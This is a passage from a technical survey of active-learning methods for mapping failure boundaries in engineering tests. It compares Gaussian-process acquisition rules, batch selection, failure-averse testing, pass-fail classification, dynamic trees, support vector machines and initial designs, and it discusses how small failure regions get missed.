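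Used alone, this score can stall the search. If the surrogate labels every point safe before the first run, no run can enlarge the safe region, and the rule keeps choosing the points that look safest, because runs there are least likely to shrink it. Zanette and colleagues therefore keep the score from falling below a tiny multiple of σ(x⁺). On a finite grid, this guarantees that the search keeps returning to every point for as long as it runs.

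The rule can also handle thresholds that may change during a design project, by adding up the scores for several values of t. If every possible threshold counts equally, the rule minimizes the sum of the standard deviations over the grid. Reducing uncertainty everywhere is thus a sensible policy for a tester who has no idea yet where the threshold will be.

Stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR), another look-ahead rule, chooses the run expected to leave the least uncertainty about success and failure, averaged over the parameter space. CLoVER does the same but measures uncertainty by entropy.

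Look-ahead rules average over a set of reference points meant to represent the whole parameter space, and in many dimensions no set small enough to compute with can do this. Cole and colleagues tested CLoVER with 1,000 reference points on three functions. It did very well with two parameters and poorly with three and six. In the three-parameter problem, the failure regions filled one ten-thousandth of the space, so the expected number of reference points inside them was only 0.1. Adding points improves results slowly because the computation CLoVER needs grows with the square of their number.

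For this reason, researchers working on problems with many parameters have often gone back to one-point rules. Beachy and Grandhi (2026), in *Active learning of constraint boundaries using expected magnitude of incorrectness*, propose a new one for hypersonic aircraft, where heating links the aerodynamics to the structure and a designer has to vary the parameters of both at once. Their score depends on how large a prediction error might be, as well as how likely it is. It works with a Gaussian process or with a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates the uncertainty. They report that it did well against existing one-point rules on test functions, and also applied it to a limit on the lift of a hypersonic wing.

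### How the rules compare

Cole and colleagues' comparison is the most informative for rare failures, because failures in all three of their test functions filled less than 1 per cent of the space and formed at least two separate regions. They repeated each search 30 times and measured the share of the failure region that the final map identified and the error in its estimated volume. With two parameters and 30 runs, all the rules identified a similar share by the end, but the two entropy-based rules reached it sooner. With three parameters and 200 runs, contour expected improvement identified the largest share of the six failure regions, but its error in their total volume was far larger than the entropy rule's. With six parameters and 500 runs, the entropy rule identified a large share of the failure region, and its volume error was nearly ten times smaller than those of the other rules.

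The rules also differed in how long they took to choose runs. Planning the six-parameter search took 4.4 minutes with the entropy rule, 59 with contour expected improvement, 109 with SUR and 428 with CLoVER. The programs were written in different languages, so only the large differences are informative. Each rule chose 440 of the 500 runs, after an initial 60, so CLoVER took about a minute per choice and SUR about 15 seconds. Neither delay would matter for a simulation that takes an hour.

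Ngo and colleagues compared their floored rule with straddle, LSE, TruVaR and the rule of Zanette and colleagues on six tasks. One task involved a learned system, a neural network trained to read handwritten digits. The search had to find the combinations of scaling, rotation and shear under which the network misread fewer than 4 per cent of the digits. The floored rule was the most accurate on all six tasks, averaged over ten repetitions. Its lead was large where the target region consisted of many small pieces that together filled 7 or 8 per cent of the space, and small on two tasks where the region filled about a third. However, Ngo and colleagues selected ε from five values and left the other rules at their recommended settings, which may account for part of the lead.

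The criterion used to compare rules can matter as much as the choice of rule. Zanette and colleagues found their look-ahead rule more accurate than straddle and LSE on two test functions, but they judged all three by the cautious 97.5 per cent criterion that only their rule is designed to satisfy. They also used a driving simulation to find how precise a car's steering and acceleration must be to keep hard braking rare. With 20 runs each, straddle and LSE spread their runs out, while the look-ahead rule placed its runs close together and so marked out a region that could be classified as acceptable with confidence. A tester might prefer that result if they need only one region that is certainly safe, but not if they need the whole boundary.

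Two recent papers suggest that the formula often makes little difference. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) compares several rules, including a new one, on test functions. None clearly outperformed plain uncertainty sampling, which places the next run where the surrogate is least certain, and none was markedly worse. For problems with many parameters, Ngo and colleagues (2026) use a method that combines a search of the whole space with searches of small local regions. They replaced its usual rule, straddle, first with the floored rule and then with Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the prediction at each candidate and uses its distance from the threshold. With either replacement, the method still beat its competitors on most problems.

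These results are consistent with each other if the choice of rule matters most when failures are rare or scattered. Any reasonable rule soon has runs on both sides of the boundary when the failure region fills a third of the space. But if the region fills only a thousandth, a rule that explores too little may never find part of it, and one that ignores the threshold places most of its runs elsewhere. A tester who doesn't know which case applies has good reason to use a one-point rule that takes little compute, such as straddle or entropy with the coarse random search, and to put the effort into the surrogate and the first runs.

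### Choosing several runs at once

A tester with ten computers wants to choose ten runs at a time. Taking the ten candidates with the highest scores works badly because candidates close to a good one also score well, so the ten runs would be close together and give mostly the same information.

The usual solution works because the tester can update σ without waiting for results. The tester chooses the first run of the batch as usual and adds its location to the surrogate as if the run had taken place. This reduces σ near that location but leaves the mean unchanged, since there is no result yet. The tester then rescores the candidates, picks the second run, and repeats this until the batch is full. Betti and colleagues describe this as the general approach for rules based on Gaussian processes. When the results arrive, the tester updates the mean and the length scale as well.

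In the three-candidate example, suppose B has a neighbour with the same prediction, 0.5 ± 0.6 metres, and therefore the same straddle score, 0.68. Their correlation is 0.9, so adding B to the batch lowers the neighbour's standard deviation to 0.26 metres and its score to 0.01. If C and A are far enough away to be unaffected, they come next, and the batch covers three different places.

The method needs more care with the entropy rule, because a point exactly on the predicted boundary keeps the maximum entropy however small σ becomes. A run already in the batch therefore narrows the peak beside it but does not lower it. Cole and colleagues draw new random candidates for every choice, which makes the narrow peaks easy to miss. If the climb still ends very close to a run in the batch, they go back to the random candidate where it started.

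Choosing runs in batches loses some information, because the later runs in a batch are chosen before the earlier results can update the predicted boundary. With batches of five runs for the two-parameter function and ten for the others, Cole and colleagues still got maps about as accurate as with single runs. The six-parameter search needed 44 rounds instead of 440. At three minutes per run, that would cut the waiting time from 22 hours to a little over two. The time spent choosing runs also fell, from 4.4 minutes to 0.8.

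One can also choose all the runs of a batch jointly. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, describe what is known about the boundary's location by a probability distribution. They look for the set of runs that they expect to change this distribution most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of information gained. The search adjusts the coordinates of all the runs together, so it can find combinations that are useful only as a group. It also takes a lot of computation. In their examples, each choice took 50 rounds of optimization with 5,000 random samples per round.

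On a two-parameter test function with four initial runs and nine chosen ones, this rule mislabelled fewer points than SUR and estimated the failure probability more accurately. The runs were chosen one at a time, so the result supports the information measure more than the joint choice of batches.

### When a failed run does damage

In a simulation, a failed run costs no more than a successful one. In a real test, hitting a barrier 10 metres from the centreline may destroy the vehicle. The rules above are dangerous for such tests because a run on the predicted boundary fails about half the time.

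The standard remedy, as Li and colleagues formulate it, is to maximize the score a(x) only over points where the surrogate gives a high enough probability of success:

maximize a(x) subject to 1 − P(x) ≥ 1 − γ,

where γ is the risk that the tester accepts for one run, often 5 per cent. Consider the mirror images of the three candidates, with predictions 0.1, 0.5 and 2 metres on the success side of the threshold and the same standard deviations. Their probabilities of failure are 31, 20 and 5 per cent (4.8, to be exact), so only C is admissible, whatever the score. A tester who wants to get closer to the boundary has to reduce σ there first, with runs that are further inside the safe region.

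If every run carried the full 5 per cent risk, a series of 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2021) limits the risk of the whole series instead. For N runs and a total risk γ, it allows each run a risk of γ/N. In the paper's experiments γ was 0.001 and N was 20, so each run could have a failure probability of at most 0.00005. That requires the prediction to be at least 3.9 standard deviations on the safe side of the threshold, and all three mirrored candidates fall well short of that.

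Such a strict limit could confine the search to a small area around the first runs, so Lee and colleagues combine two scores. The first favours runs that reduce uncertainty about the quantity the engineers want to predict. The second favours runs that expand the safe region, using a version of contour expected improvement that counts only results on the safe side of the threshold. A weight sets the balance between them. In their main application, giving the second score some weight made the tests safer, because the search can avoid the boundary only if the surrogate predicts roughly where it is.

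That application was the assembly of aircraft fuselages from composite material. Ten hydraulic actuators push a fuselage section into shape, each with a force of up to 1,000 pounds, and the wrong combination can crack it. Lee and colleagues used a simulation in place of a real fuselage, made 20 first runs, and let each rule choose 20 more. They repeated this ten times:

| Rule | Average failures in 20 chosen runs | Average prediction error (microinches) |
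|---|---|---|
| Largest variance (ALM) | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Largest average reduction in variance (ALC) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random choice | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Failure-averse rule | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The two variance rules caused about ten times as many failures as random choice, even though neither is designed to find failures. Most of the parameter space was safe, and the failures probably lay among the extreme forces, where the surrogate's predictions were most uncertain. The failure-averse rule avoided nearly all failures, but it led to predictions that were 26 to 38 per cent less accurate than those from the variance rules.

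However, the limit on risk did not hold. With a total risk of 0.001, one series in a thousand should have a failure, but one of the ten did. When Lee and colleagues lowered the stress that counts as failure, four of the ten series had at least one failure, and the average of 0.5 failures per series was hardly better than the 0.6 from random choice. In a separate test with two parameters, five of ten series had failures. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the surrogate's probabilities are correct. Far out in the tail of the distribution, these probabilities depend heavily on the length scale, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen runs. Testers should therefore use γ to adjust how cautious the method is, and not take it as the actual risk.

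The first runs also need to avoid failure. Lee and colleagues spread theirs over the whole parameter space, and in the two-parameter test two or three of the ten failed before the cautious rule was first used. In a physical test, as Li and colleagues describe, an expert usually supplies first runs from the middle of a region known to be safe, and the search works outwards from there. It therefore approaches the boundary only from the safe side. The map can show how far safe operation extends, but it extrapolates beyond that, and the search cannot reach a safe region separated from the first by failures.

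Some physical tests, such as measurements on a running engine, also leave little time to choose the next run. Li and colleagues do most of the computation before the test, by training a neural network to propose informative and safe runs on a large number of artificial functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The training penalty increases with the probability of failure but is constant below γ, so the network gains nothing by reducing the probability further. In the real test, the network proposes each run directly, without fitting a surrogate or searching for a maximum.

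In Li and colleagues' comparison, the network chose runs 10 to 600 times faster than conventional methods. For a fluid system with seven parameters, each choice took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for a fast version of the usual approach. On every task, more than 95 per cent of the network's runs were safe, as intended. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of the conventional methods on most tasks and slightly worse on two, including the fluid system. The network offers no formal guarantee of safety, but Li and colleagues point out that other methods' guarantees depend on having good settings for the Gaussian process before the first run, which testers rarely do.

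## Pass-fail results, random results and sudden jumps

The Gaussian process described so far needs a number from every run, and it works best when that number changes gradually with the test conditions and varies little between repeated runs. In many tests, though, a run returns only pass or fail, repeated runs under the same conditions give different results, or the performance measure jumps from clear success to gross failure with nothing in between.

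### Gaussian process classification

A walking robot trying to cross an obstacle either gets over or falls, and there may be no sensible number for how close it came to falling. If a tester recorded failures as 1 and successes as 0 and fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to those numbers, the predictions would include impossible values such as 1.3, and the smooth curve could not follow the step from 0 to 1.

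Gaussian process classification models pass-fail results using a hidden function f of the test conditions x. The function can take any real value, and a run at x fails with probability Φ(f(x)). A value of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of failure, 1 means 84 per cent and −2 means about 2 per cent. A failed run doesn't reveal f(x), but it makes high values of f more plausible at x and nearby.

After such indirect evidence, the exact distribution of f is no longer normal, so the software replaces it with a normal distribution that resembles it. Lyu and colleagues match the position and curvature of its peak. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, search for the normal distribution that fits it most closely overall. Either way, the tester gets a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the hidden function, and the probability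 that a run at x fails is

P(x) = Φ(μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x))).

If μ is 1, this gives a probability of 84 per cent when f is known exactly and 67 per cent when σ is 2, because uncertainty about f moves the probability towards one half. The predicted boundary is where P(x) = 0.5, or equivalently μ(x) = 0.

Here σ also depends on the pass-fail results, unlike in an ordinary Gaussian process with fixed settings. A tester choosing a batch of runs therefore can't update σ exactly before the results arrive, and the look-ahead formulas for measured results don't apply.

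### Looking ahead to two possible verdicts

When a run returns only pass or fail, a look-ahead rule could refit the model for each possible result and average the two resulting maps, weighted by the probability of each result. Doing this for thousands of candidates would take too long. Letham and colleagues showed that refitting is unnecessary if the rule depends only on the probability that each point belongs to the success region.

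Call this probability S(x). Let x⁺ be the candidate, and let Z be the probability that a run at x⁺ fails *and* that x belongs to the success region. By the definition of conditional probability, S(x) changes to

Z / P(x⁺) if the run fails, and

(S(x) − Z) / (1 − P(x⁺)) if it succeeds.

Z is the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below given limits, which standard routines compute quickly. Suppose f has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at both points, with a correlation of 0.8. Then S(x) and P(x⁺) are both 0.5 and Z is 0.154. A failed run lowers the chance that x belongs to the success region from 50 to 31 per cent, and a successful run raises it to 69 per cent.

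Letham and colleagues used these probabilities to build three kinds of look-ahead rule. The first chooses runs to reduce the expected number of wrong labels, the second to reduce the entropy of the labels, and the third to change the estimated size of the region the most. The first two have a global version, which adds up the effect over 500 reference points, and a local version, which counts only the effect at the candidate. The third is always global.

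They compared these rules with straddle and with quasi-random search, which spreads runs evenly without using their results. With two parameters, every rule aimed at the boundary did better than quasi-random search, and straddle was among the best. With eight parameters, straddle and both local rules did worse than quasi-random search. The global entropy rule and the size rule did well throughout. The pattern was the same in a model of human vision with eight adjustable image properties. The team had fitted this model to 1,000 responses from one of its members.

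The local rules failed because they placed too many runs at the edges of the parameter space. On a six-parameter function, 99 per cent of the runs chosen by the local entropy rule lay near an edge, compared with 80 per cent for its global version, 55 per cent for the size rule and 47 per cent for quasi-random search. Uncertainty is highest at the edges, but a run there reveals little about the rest of the space. When results are measured values, one run at an edge lowers σ enough for the search to move elsewhere. In these tests the pass-fail results were partly random, so σ hardly fell and the local rules kept returning to the edges.

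Cole and colleagues found nearly the opposite for measured results, but their failure regions were so small that a global rule's reference points could easily miss them. A global rule for pass-fail results would have the same problem, so neither study shows which rule is best for finding rare failures in many dimensions from such results.

Exploring enough seems to matter more than calculating a rule exactly. Lyu and colleagues had earlier used an approximate formula for the global rule that reduces wrong labels. In tests by Letham and colleagues, the approximation generally beat the exact version, which explored too little with eight parameters. The global rules are also fast enough to be practical. With 250 results, they took between half a second and a second to choose a run.

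### Dynamic trees

Dynamic trees divide the parameter space into boxes, as the treed Gaussian process does, but make a much simpler prediction in each. Taddy, Gramacy and Polson (2009), in *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design*, designed them so that the tester can update the model after every run without refitting it from scratch. For pass-fail results, each box needs only two counts, the number of runs n and the number of failures k. The estimated chance of failure in the box is (k + ½) / (n + 1), which is 0.9 after four failures in four runs and 0.1 after four successes.

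Many trees can fit the same runs, so the method keeps a large set of them, typically 1,000. When a new result arrives, the method first draws a new set of 1,000 from the old one, weighting each tree by the probability it had assigned to that result. A tree that had given it 0.9 ends up with nine times as many copies, on average, as one that had given it 0.1. Each tree in the new set may then change, but only around the box that contains the new run. It can stay as it is, merge the box with its neighbour in the tree, or cut the box in two at a random place. The method chooses among these options at random, favouring those that fit the results well and penalizing trees with many cuts.

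Suppose a box contains eight runs of the vehicle, with four successes at headings below 10 degrees and four failures above. Without a cut, this sequence of results has a probability of 0.0011. A cut at 10 degrees raises the probability to 0.075, 70 times as high. If two cuts already lead to this box, the standard penalty for another divides that gain by roughly ten, so the version with the new cut is about seven times as probable as the version without it.

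To predict the result of a new run, the program finds the box that contains the run in each tree and averages the 1,000 estimates. He used dynamic trees for the simulator of an adaptive flight controller and defined the boundary as the points where the average is 0.5. He also suggested making cuts more likely in boxes that contain the boundary, to make the boxes there smaller.

The averaging is essential because a single tree turns the vehicle's sloping boundary into a staircase. Averaging a thousand trees with steps in different places gives something closer to a slope. Results also depend somewhat on the order of the runs, because each tree grows from the previous one, and random error accumulates over a long series.

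Trees are fast and cope well with uneven functions. Taddy and colleagues tested them on measured results from a two-parameter function whose features all lie in one corner. After 75 runs, trees with a constant in each box had a typical error less than a third of an ordinary Gaussian process's. On a smooth five-parameter function with 200 runs, the trees' error was more than three times the Gaussian process's. A tester with a smooth performance measure therefore has little reason to use trees.

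### How many repeats a success rate needs

Gusts of wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other traffic can make a vehicle succeed in one run and fail in the next, even when the tester sets the same conditions. Each point then has a success rate instead of being simply safe or unsafe, and the boundary is the set of points where that rate equals a value the tester chooses, such as 90 per cent. In the classification model, a success rate of 90 per cent corresponds to f = −1.28, so the search is for points where f has that value instead of zero.

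Estimating a rate from repeats alone takes a surprising number of runs. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the success rate at one point is 50 or 60 per cent, and decides for 60 if more than 55 per cent of the runs succeed. With n runs, the observed rate has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points. With 25 runs this is 10 points, as large as the difference itself. To keep the risk of a wrong decision at 5 per cent, the 5-point distance to the dividing line must be 1.645 standard errors, so

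n = (1.645 × 50 / 5)² ≈ 270.

At three minutes per run, testing a single point this way takes more than 13 hours. Distinguishing 50 from 55 per cent takes four times as many runs, about 1,080, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Distinguishing 50 from 90 per cent takes only 13 runs.

Randomness in pass-fail results is a problem mainly near the boundary, where active learning places its runs. Letham and colleagues looked for points where people answer 75 per cent of questions correctly, in a task where guessing would get 50 per cent right. A single answer at such a point has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the rate of correct answers varies by only 0.5 over the entire space.

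A surrogate model reduces the number of runs needed at each point by pooling results from neighbouring points. If the success rate changes slowly, 270 runs scattered over a small area can be used to estimate the rate at its centre nearly as well as 270 repeats there, and they also show in which direction the rate is rising. The selection rule should score uncertainty about the rate rather than about the next result, because the next result is most uncertain where the rate is 50 per cent, even if the tester already knows the rate there.

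### Measured results with random scatter

A random test may still return a number that varies from run to run, such as a distance. The tester then has to decide whether to define the boundary by the average distance or by the success rate. Both give the same boundary if the scatter is symmetrical and the required success rate is 50 per cent, but not in general. For example, if a run succeeds when the distance is below 10 metres, and nine runs in ten reach 9 metres while the tenth reaches 29, then 90 per cent of the runs succeed but the average is 11 metres, which is over the threshold.

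Occasional extreme results also distort the fit. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes normally distributed noise, which makes a result five standard deviations from the average nearly impossible, so the predicted curve bends towards it. Lyu and colleagues compared this model with three alternatives. The first assumes Student-t noise, which gives extreme results a higher probability and so reduces their influence. The second, the Student-t process, also replaces the normal distribution of g with a Student-t distribution. The third, Gaussian process classification, uses only the sign of each result.

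They tested the models on functions of one, two and six parameters, with four kinds of noise and four selection rules, and repeated every combination 100 times. For the six-parameter function and 1,000 runs, these were the average percentages of the space that each model mislabelled when combined with its best rule:

| Model | Small scatter | Large scatter | Mixture of two normal distributions | Scatter that varies over the space |
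|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, normal noise | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Gaussian process, Student-t noise | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Student-t process | 1.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| Classification | 8.0 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

Across all three functions, Student-t noise gave the lowest error in 8 of the 12 cases and normal noise in one. The Student-t model is also a cautious default, because it can estimate from the data how heavy the tails are and comes close to normal noise when there are no outliers. Classification did better with one or two parameters than with six, and it was the best model with one parameter and varying scatter. With six parameters, discarding the size of every result increased the error more than the protection from outliers reduced it.

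With one or two parameters, the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of model, and Lyu and colleagues recommend rules that need little computation, such as a version of straddle whose multiplier rises as σ falls. With six parameters, a global look-ahead rule was usually the most accurate, which agrees with the later results for pass-fail verdicts.

They also compared repeating runs at the same point with spreading them out. In their example from finance, the owner of an option on two shares has to decide at which prices to exercise it, and a better boundary brings a higher average payoff. With an ordinary Gaussian process and a selection rule choosing the points, the average payoff was 1.45 both for 15 runs at each of 80 points and for 48 runs at each of 25 points. When the points were fixed in advance, it fell to 1.43 with 80 points and 1.34 with 25. The average of many runs is closer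 to normally distributed than a single run, so the ordinary noise model was about as good as the alternatives in this example. Repeats also keep the matrix K smaller, because it has one row per point instead of one per run. The result may not carry over to problems with more parameters, where 25 points cover very little of the space.

### Why a jump defeats a smooth model

Suppose the vehicle stays within 9.5 metres of the centreline up to a critical heading. Beyond that heading, a wheel slips off the edge of the runway and the vehicle ends up 30 metres from the centreline. No heading gives a distance of exactly 10 metres, but the boundary is still sharp.

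A Gaussian process with a smooth covariance function fits a gradual rise across the gap between runs on either side of a jump. For example, suppose runs at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees reach 9.5, 9.5, 30 and 30 metres, the length scale is 10 degrees, s is 10 metres and m is the average result. The predicted boundary is at 10.3 degrees, wherever the jump lies between 10 and 20, because the threshold is much closer to 9.5 than to 30. At 15 degrees, the model predicts 19.8 metres, give or take 1.0. Failure there is almost certain according to the model, but a run would succeed if the jump were at 18 degrees. The curve also swings too far on either side of the rise, and at 5 degrees it predicts 6 metres instead of 9.5. A shorter length scale would leave more uncertainty in the gap, but also everywhere else, so more runs would be needed.

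Using only the pass-fail results works better here. The runs succeeded at 0 and 10 degrees and failed at 20 and 30, so a sensible guess for the boundary is 15 degrees, midway between 10 and 20. A run at 15 halves the gap, as bisection would.

### Following the boundary with a support vector machine

Betti and colleagues make this kind of guess in several dimensions with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that looks for the surface with the widest margin between two groups of points. It labels x by the sign of

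h(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where yᵢ is 1 if run i reached the threshold and −1 if it did not. Every run thus contributes a bump that pulls its surroundings towards its own label, and the estimated boundary is where h(x) = 0. The fitting procedure sets most of the weights αᵢ to zero. The runs with non-zero weights, the support vectors, lie close to the boundary, so h is quick to calculate even after many runs.

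The obvious way to choose the next run is to take the candidate with the smallest |h(x)|. Searches that do this tend to keep sampling the same stretch of boundary. Betti and colleagues instead spread candidates along the entire estimated boundary with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a sampling method that imitates a moving particle. They define an energy

U(x) = ½ β h(x)²,

which is zero on the estimated boundary and rises on both sides, like a valley whose floor follows the boundary. The program puts a particle near the floor, gives it a random push and calculates its path for ten short steps. The slopes push the particle back whenever it climbs, but nothing slows its movement along the valley, so it covers a long distance before the next random push. A final check accepts or rejects each move to correct for errors in the calculated path. The constant β sets how narrow the valley is. The team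 used 50 throughout, and values between 10 and 100 made little difference.

Ten such particles produce 2,000 candidates. The program picks a batch of five or ten that lie far from one another and from earlier runs. The tester runs the batch, refits the classifier and repeats. In tests with up to ten parameters and 200 runs, sampling took about a minute in total, which is negligible if a single run also takes a minute.

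The comparison with Gaussian processes used simulations with jumps or very steep changes. Betti and colleagues scored each map by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of true positives that the map finds, and equals 1 for a perfect map:

- A ball rolls over ground with two hollows and comes to rest in one of them. The three parameters are its launch speed, the rolling friction and the bounciness of the walls. A Gaussian process with the straddle rule did well at first, but in 200 repetitions with 250 runs each it never reached an F1 of 0.97. The classifiers did.
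- A genetic switch in bacteria settles into one of two states, depending on four parameters. With 250 runs, the Gaussian process never reached 0.95. Exploration along the boundary was the only method that reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of repetitions.
- Water from a broken dam flows over a hill, and the question is whether fast, shallow flow persists for more than 0.2 seconds. With four parameters and 200 runs, the Gaussian processes again failed to reach an acceptable accuracy, and exploration along the boundary was the most efficient method.

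These results support using classification rather than a single Gaussian process when g jumps. The comparison did not include treed models, which can also represent a jump, so the results do not show whether classification beats them.

Much of the improvement over simpler classifiers comes from spreading out each batch. On smooth test boundaries with two or three parameters, choosing a spread-out batch from ordinary random candidates near the boundary was often almost as good as the particle method. The particle method was clearly better with four or more parameters, where 2,000 random candidates leave large parts of the boundary uncovered. On the most winding two-parameter curve, evenly spread runs were better than any adaptive method at the start, so a tester who expects such a boundary should do more initial runs.

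The method assumes that repeated runs give the same result, so one misleading result would pull the estimated boundary towards it. The particles also follow only the classifier's current boundary, so if the first runs miss a separate failure region, the procedure has no means of directing the search there. A new threshold requires a new search, although Betti and colleagues suggest starting from the old map if the two thresholds are close.

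### Choosing a model

A few checks that need few extra runs can show which kind of result a test produces. Repeating several runs near the predicted boundary shows whether the results are random. If the search closes in on the boundary but no result falls near the threshold, the performance measure probably jumps there.

| What a run returns | Suitable model | Suitable way to choose runs |
|---|---|---|
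| A number that changes gradually and hardly scatters | Ordinary Gaussian process | Straddle, or entropy with a coarse random search |
| A number with random scatter and occasional extremes | Gaussian process with Student-t noise | Straddle for one or two parameters, global look-ahead for about six |
| Only a verdict, which may differ between repeats | Gaussian process classification | Straddle for two parameters, global look-ahead for six or more |
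| Only a verdict, with many runs or very uneven behaviour | Dynamic trees | Contour expected improvement, with some runs where variance is largest |
| A number that jumps at the boundary, the same in every repeat | Support vector machine | Spread-out batches along the estimated boundary |

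## How failure regions get missed

A selection rule that targets the boundary refines the parts of it that the surrogate already predicts. Suppose the vehicle's first runs include failures in the right-hand corner of the parameter space, but no run is near the left-hand corner. The surrogate's prediction on the left then stays close to its starting values, say a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. With the threshold at 10 metres, the predicted chance of failure there is 1 per cent and the straddle score is 1.96 × 3 − 7 = −1.12. On the predicted boundary on the right, the mean equals the threshold, so the score is 1.96 times the standard deviation σ, which is never negative. The rule therefore keeps adding runs on the right, even after σ has shrunk to a few millimetres. It never selects a run in the left-hand corner unless refitting changes the surrogate's starting values.

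Setting m equal to the threshold has the opposite effect. The score in the left-hand corner rises to 5.88, higher than at any point with a run nearby, so the rule soon selects a point there. This works well with two parameters, but with many, almost the whole space is far from any run, and the search may spend its entire budget exploring. The search therefore needs a separate mechanism for coverage, starting with the first runs.

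### Designs for the first runs

The simplest design draws every parameter at random. Engineers often draw from a normal distribution around the usual operating conditions, which, as He points out, gives dense coverage near those conditions and no guarantee anywhere. A *Latin hypercube* spreads the runs more evenly. For 25 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 25 equal slices and places one run in each slice of every parameter. The values of different parameters are still combined at random, so the design may contain no run with both a large offset and a large heading.

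An *n-factor combinatorial design* controls the combinations. It divides each range into a few bins and includes, for any n of the parameters, every combination of their bins. The idea comes from software testing, where a single input value causes most faults and faults that need four or more particular values are very rare. With five bins per parameter, He's tool produced designs of these sizes:

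| Parameters | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 98 | 654 | 4,064 | 49 million |
| 24 | 125 | 967 | 6,731 | 6 × 10^16 |

Going from 11 to 24 parameters multiplies the number of cases in a full grid by more than a billion. It multiplies the number in a 3-factor design, which covers every combination of values for any three parameters, by only 1.5. In a test of NASA air traffic software, a 3-factor set of about 6,100 cases exercised nearly as much of the code as the full set of 81 million.

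An n-factor design is certain to hit a failure region if failure depends on at most n parameters and the region contains at least one complete combination of their bins. He states a looser condition, that the boundary spans at least two bins. This guarantees a hit if the region is a box two bins wide in each parameter. But a round region of the same width may leave out a corner of every cell it touches, and the run in each of those cells could land in the missing corner. In the vehicle example, five bins per parameter give 25 cells, and neither failure triangle contains a complete cell. One random run in each cell still misses a given triangle only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for 25 runs scattered at random.

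In He's own comparison, however, the Latin hypercube did better. The test had five parameters and a single plane as the boundary. Active learning started from 126 runs of either design, and He averaged the results over ten repetitions. The Latin hypercube start gave much smaller errors in the estimated position of the plane, which He called surprising. (The thesis says that the 3-factor design had ten bins per parameter, but that would take at least 1,000 runs. Five bins would fit the number 126.)

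A plane through the whole space is hard to miss, so the first runs had probably already revealed the boundary. The test therefore measured how accurately the search located that boundary, and it does not show which design is less likely to miss small failure regions. An n-factor design makes most sense when failures are likely to come from a combination of a few parameters, while a Latin hypercube is a reasonable default when all the parameters may matter together.

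### The odds of missing a region

If a failure region fills a fraction v of the parameter space, the probability that N independent random runs all miss it is

(1 − v)^N.

To have a 95 per cent chance of hitting a failure region that fills a fraction v of the space, the tester needs about 3/v random runs. Each of the vehicle's two triangles fills 1/24 of the space, so 20 random first runs miss a given triangle 43 per cent of the time and miss at least one of the two 68 per cent of the time.

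The odds get worse quickly as parameters are added. Two circles of radius 0.2 fill a quarter of the unit square, but two spheres of the same radius in five dimensions fill only 0.34 per cent of the unit cube. He tested spheres of this kind, starting from 126 runs. For 126 random runs, the odds are:

| | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the space, both spheres | 0.34% | 2.6% |
| Chance of missing both | 65% | 4% |
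| Chance of missing at least one | 96% | 36% |
| Random runs for a 95% chance of hitting a given sphere | about 1,800 | about 230 |

The third row matters most for a safety map. At radius 0.3, the first runs nearly always find a failure, which may reassure the tester, but in more than a third of cases they miss an entire failure region. At radius 0.2, He could not obtain usable estimates of the spheres.

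A Latin hypercube of 126 runs would do little better, because hitting the failure region requires suitable values of all five parameters at once. Measuring how well each run performs can help more, because a run that lands near the region and narrowly succeeds can also reveal it. This doesn't help when runs return only pass or fail, or when the performance measure jumps at the boundary.

If every initial run succeeds, He notes, either the system works throughout the parameter space or its failure regions are too small for the design to detect. The tester cannot determine which is true from the results alone.

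### When the search favours one of two boundaries

Even when the first runs reveal two boundaries, He's version of contour expected improvement may concentrate on one of them. He measured this with two planes of equal size in five dimensions, using 126 first runs and 200 chosen ones. The tests varied the width α of the rule's band around the threshold, and some of them included largest-variance runs, typically one in ten. An ideal search would divide its runs equally between the planes. The actual divisions were:

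| Band width α | Contour rule alone | With some largest-variance runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% and 65% | not reported |
| 0.2 | 28% and 72% | 55% and 45% |
| 1 | 53% and 47% | 50% and 50% |

With the narrow band of α = 0.2, a few variance-driven runs made the division nearly even. A wide band made it almost as even without those runs, but He found that very large values of α gave poor results overall. The evidence is thin, because the averages come from only five or ten repetitions (the thesis gives both numbers) and the printed variances cannot be right. One variance is printed as 0.5 for a share that averages 72 per cent, but the variance of such a share cannot exceed about 0.2, so it is unclear how much the division varied between repetitions.

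In a Gaussian process, σ does not depend on the results, so a mistaken prediction of success cannot keep runs chosen by the largest-variance rule away from a region. This makes the rule useful for finding missed failure regions, but it also makes the rule bad at tracing a boundary.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a simpler mixture, in which each run tests a random point with probability γ and a point chosen by the straddle rule otherwise. If γ is 10 per cent, about 20 of 200 runs will be random, and there is an 82 per cent chance that all 20 will miss a region that fills 1 per cent of the space. A small random share can stop the search from neglecting a large region, but the tester still needs enough initial runs.

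### Exploring first and refining later

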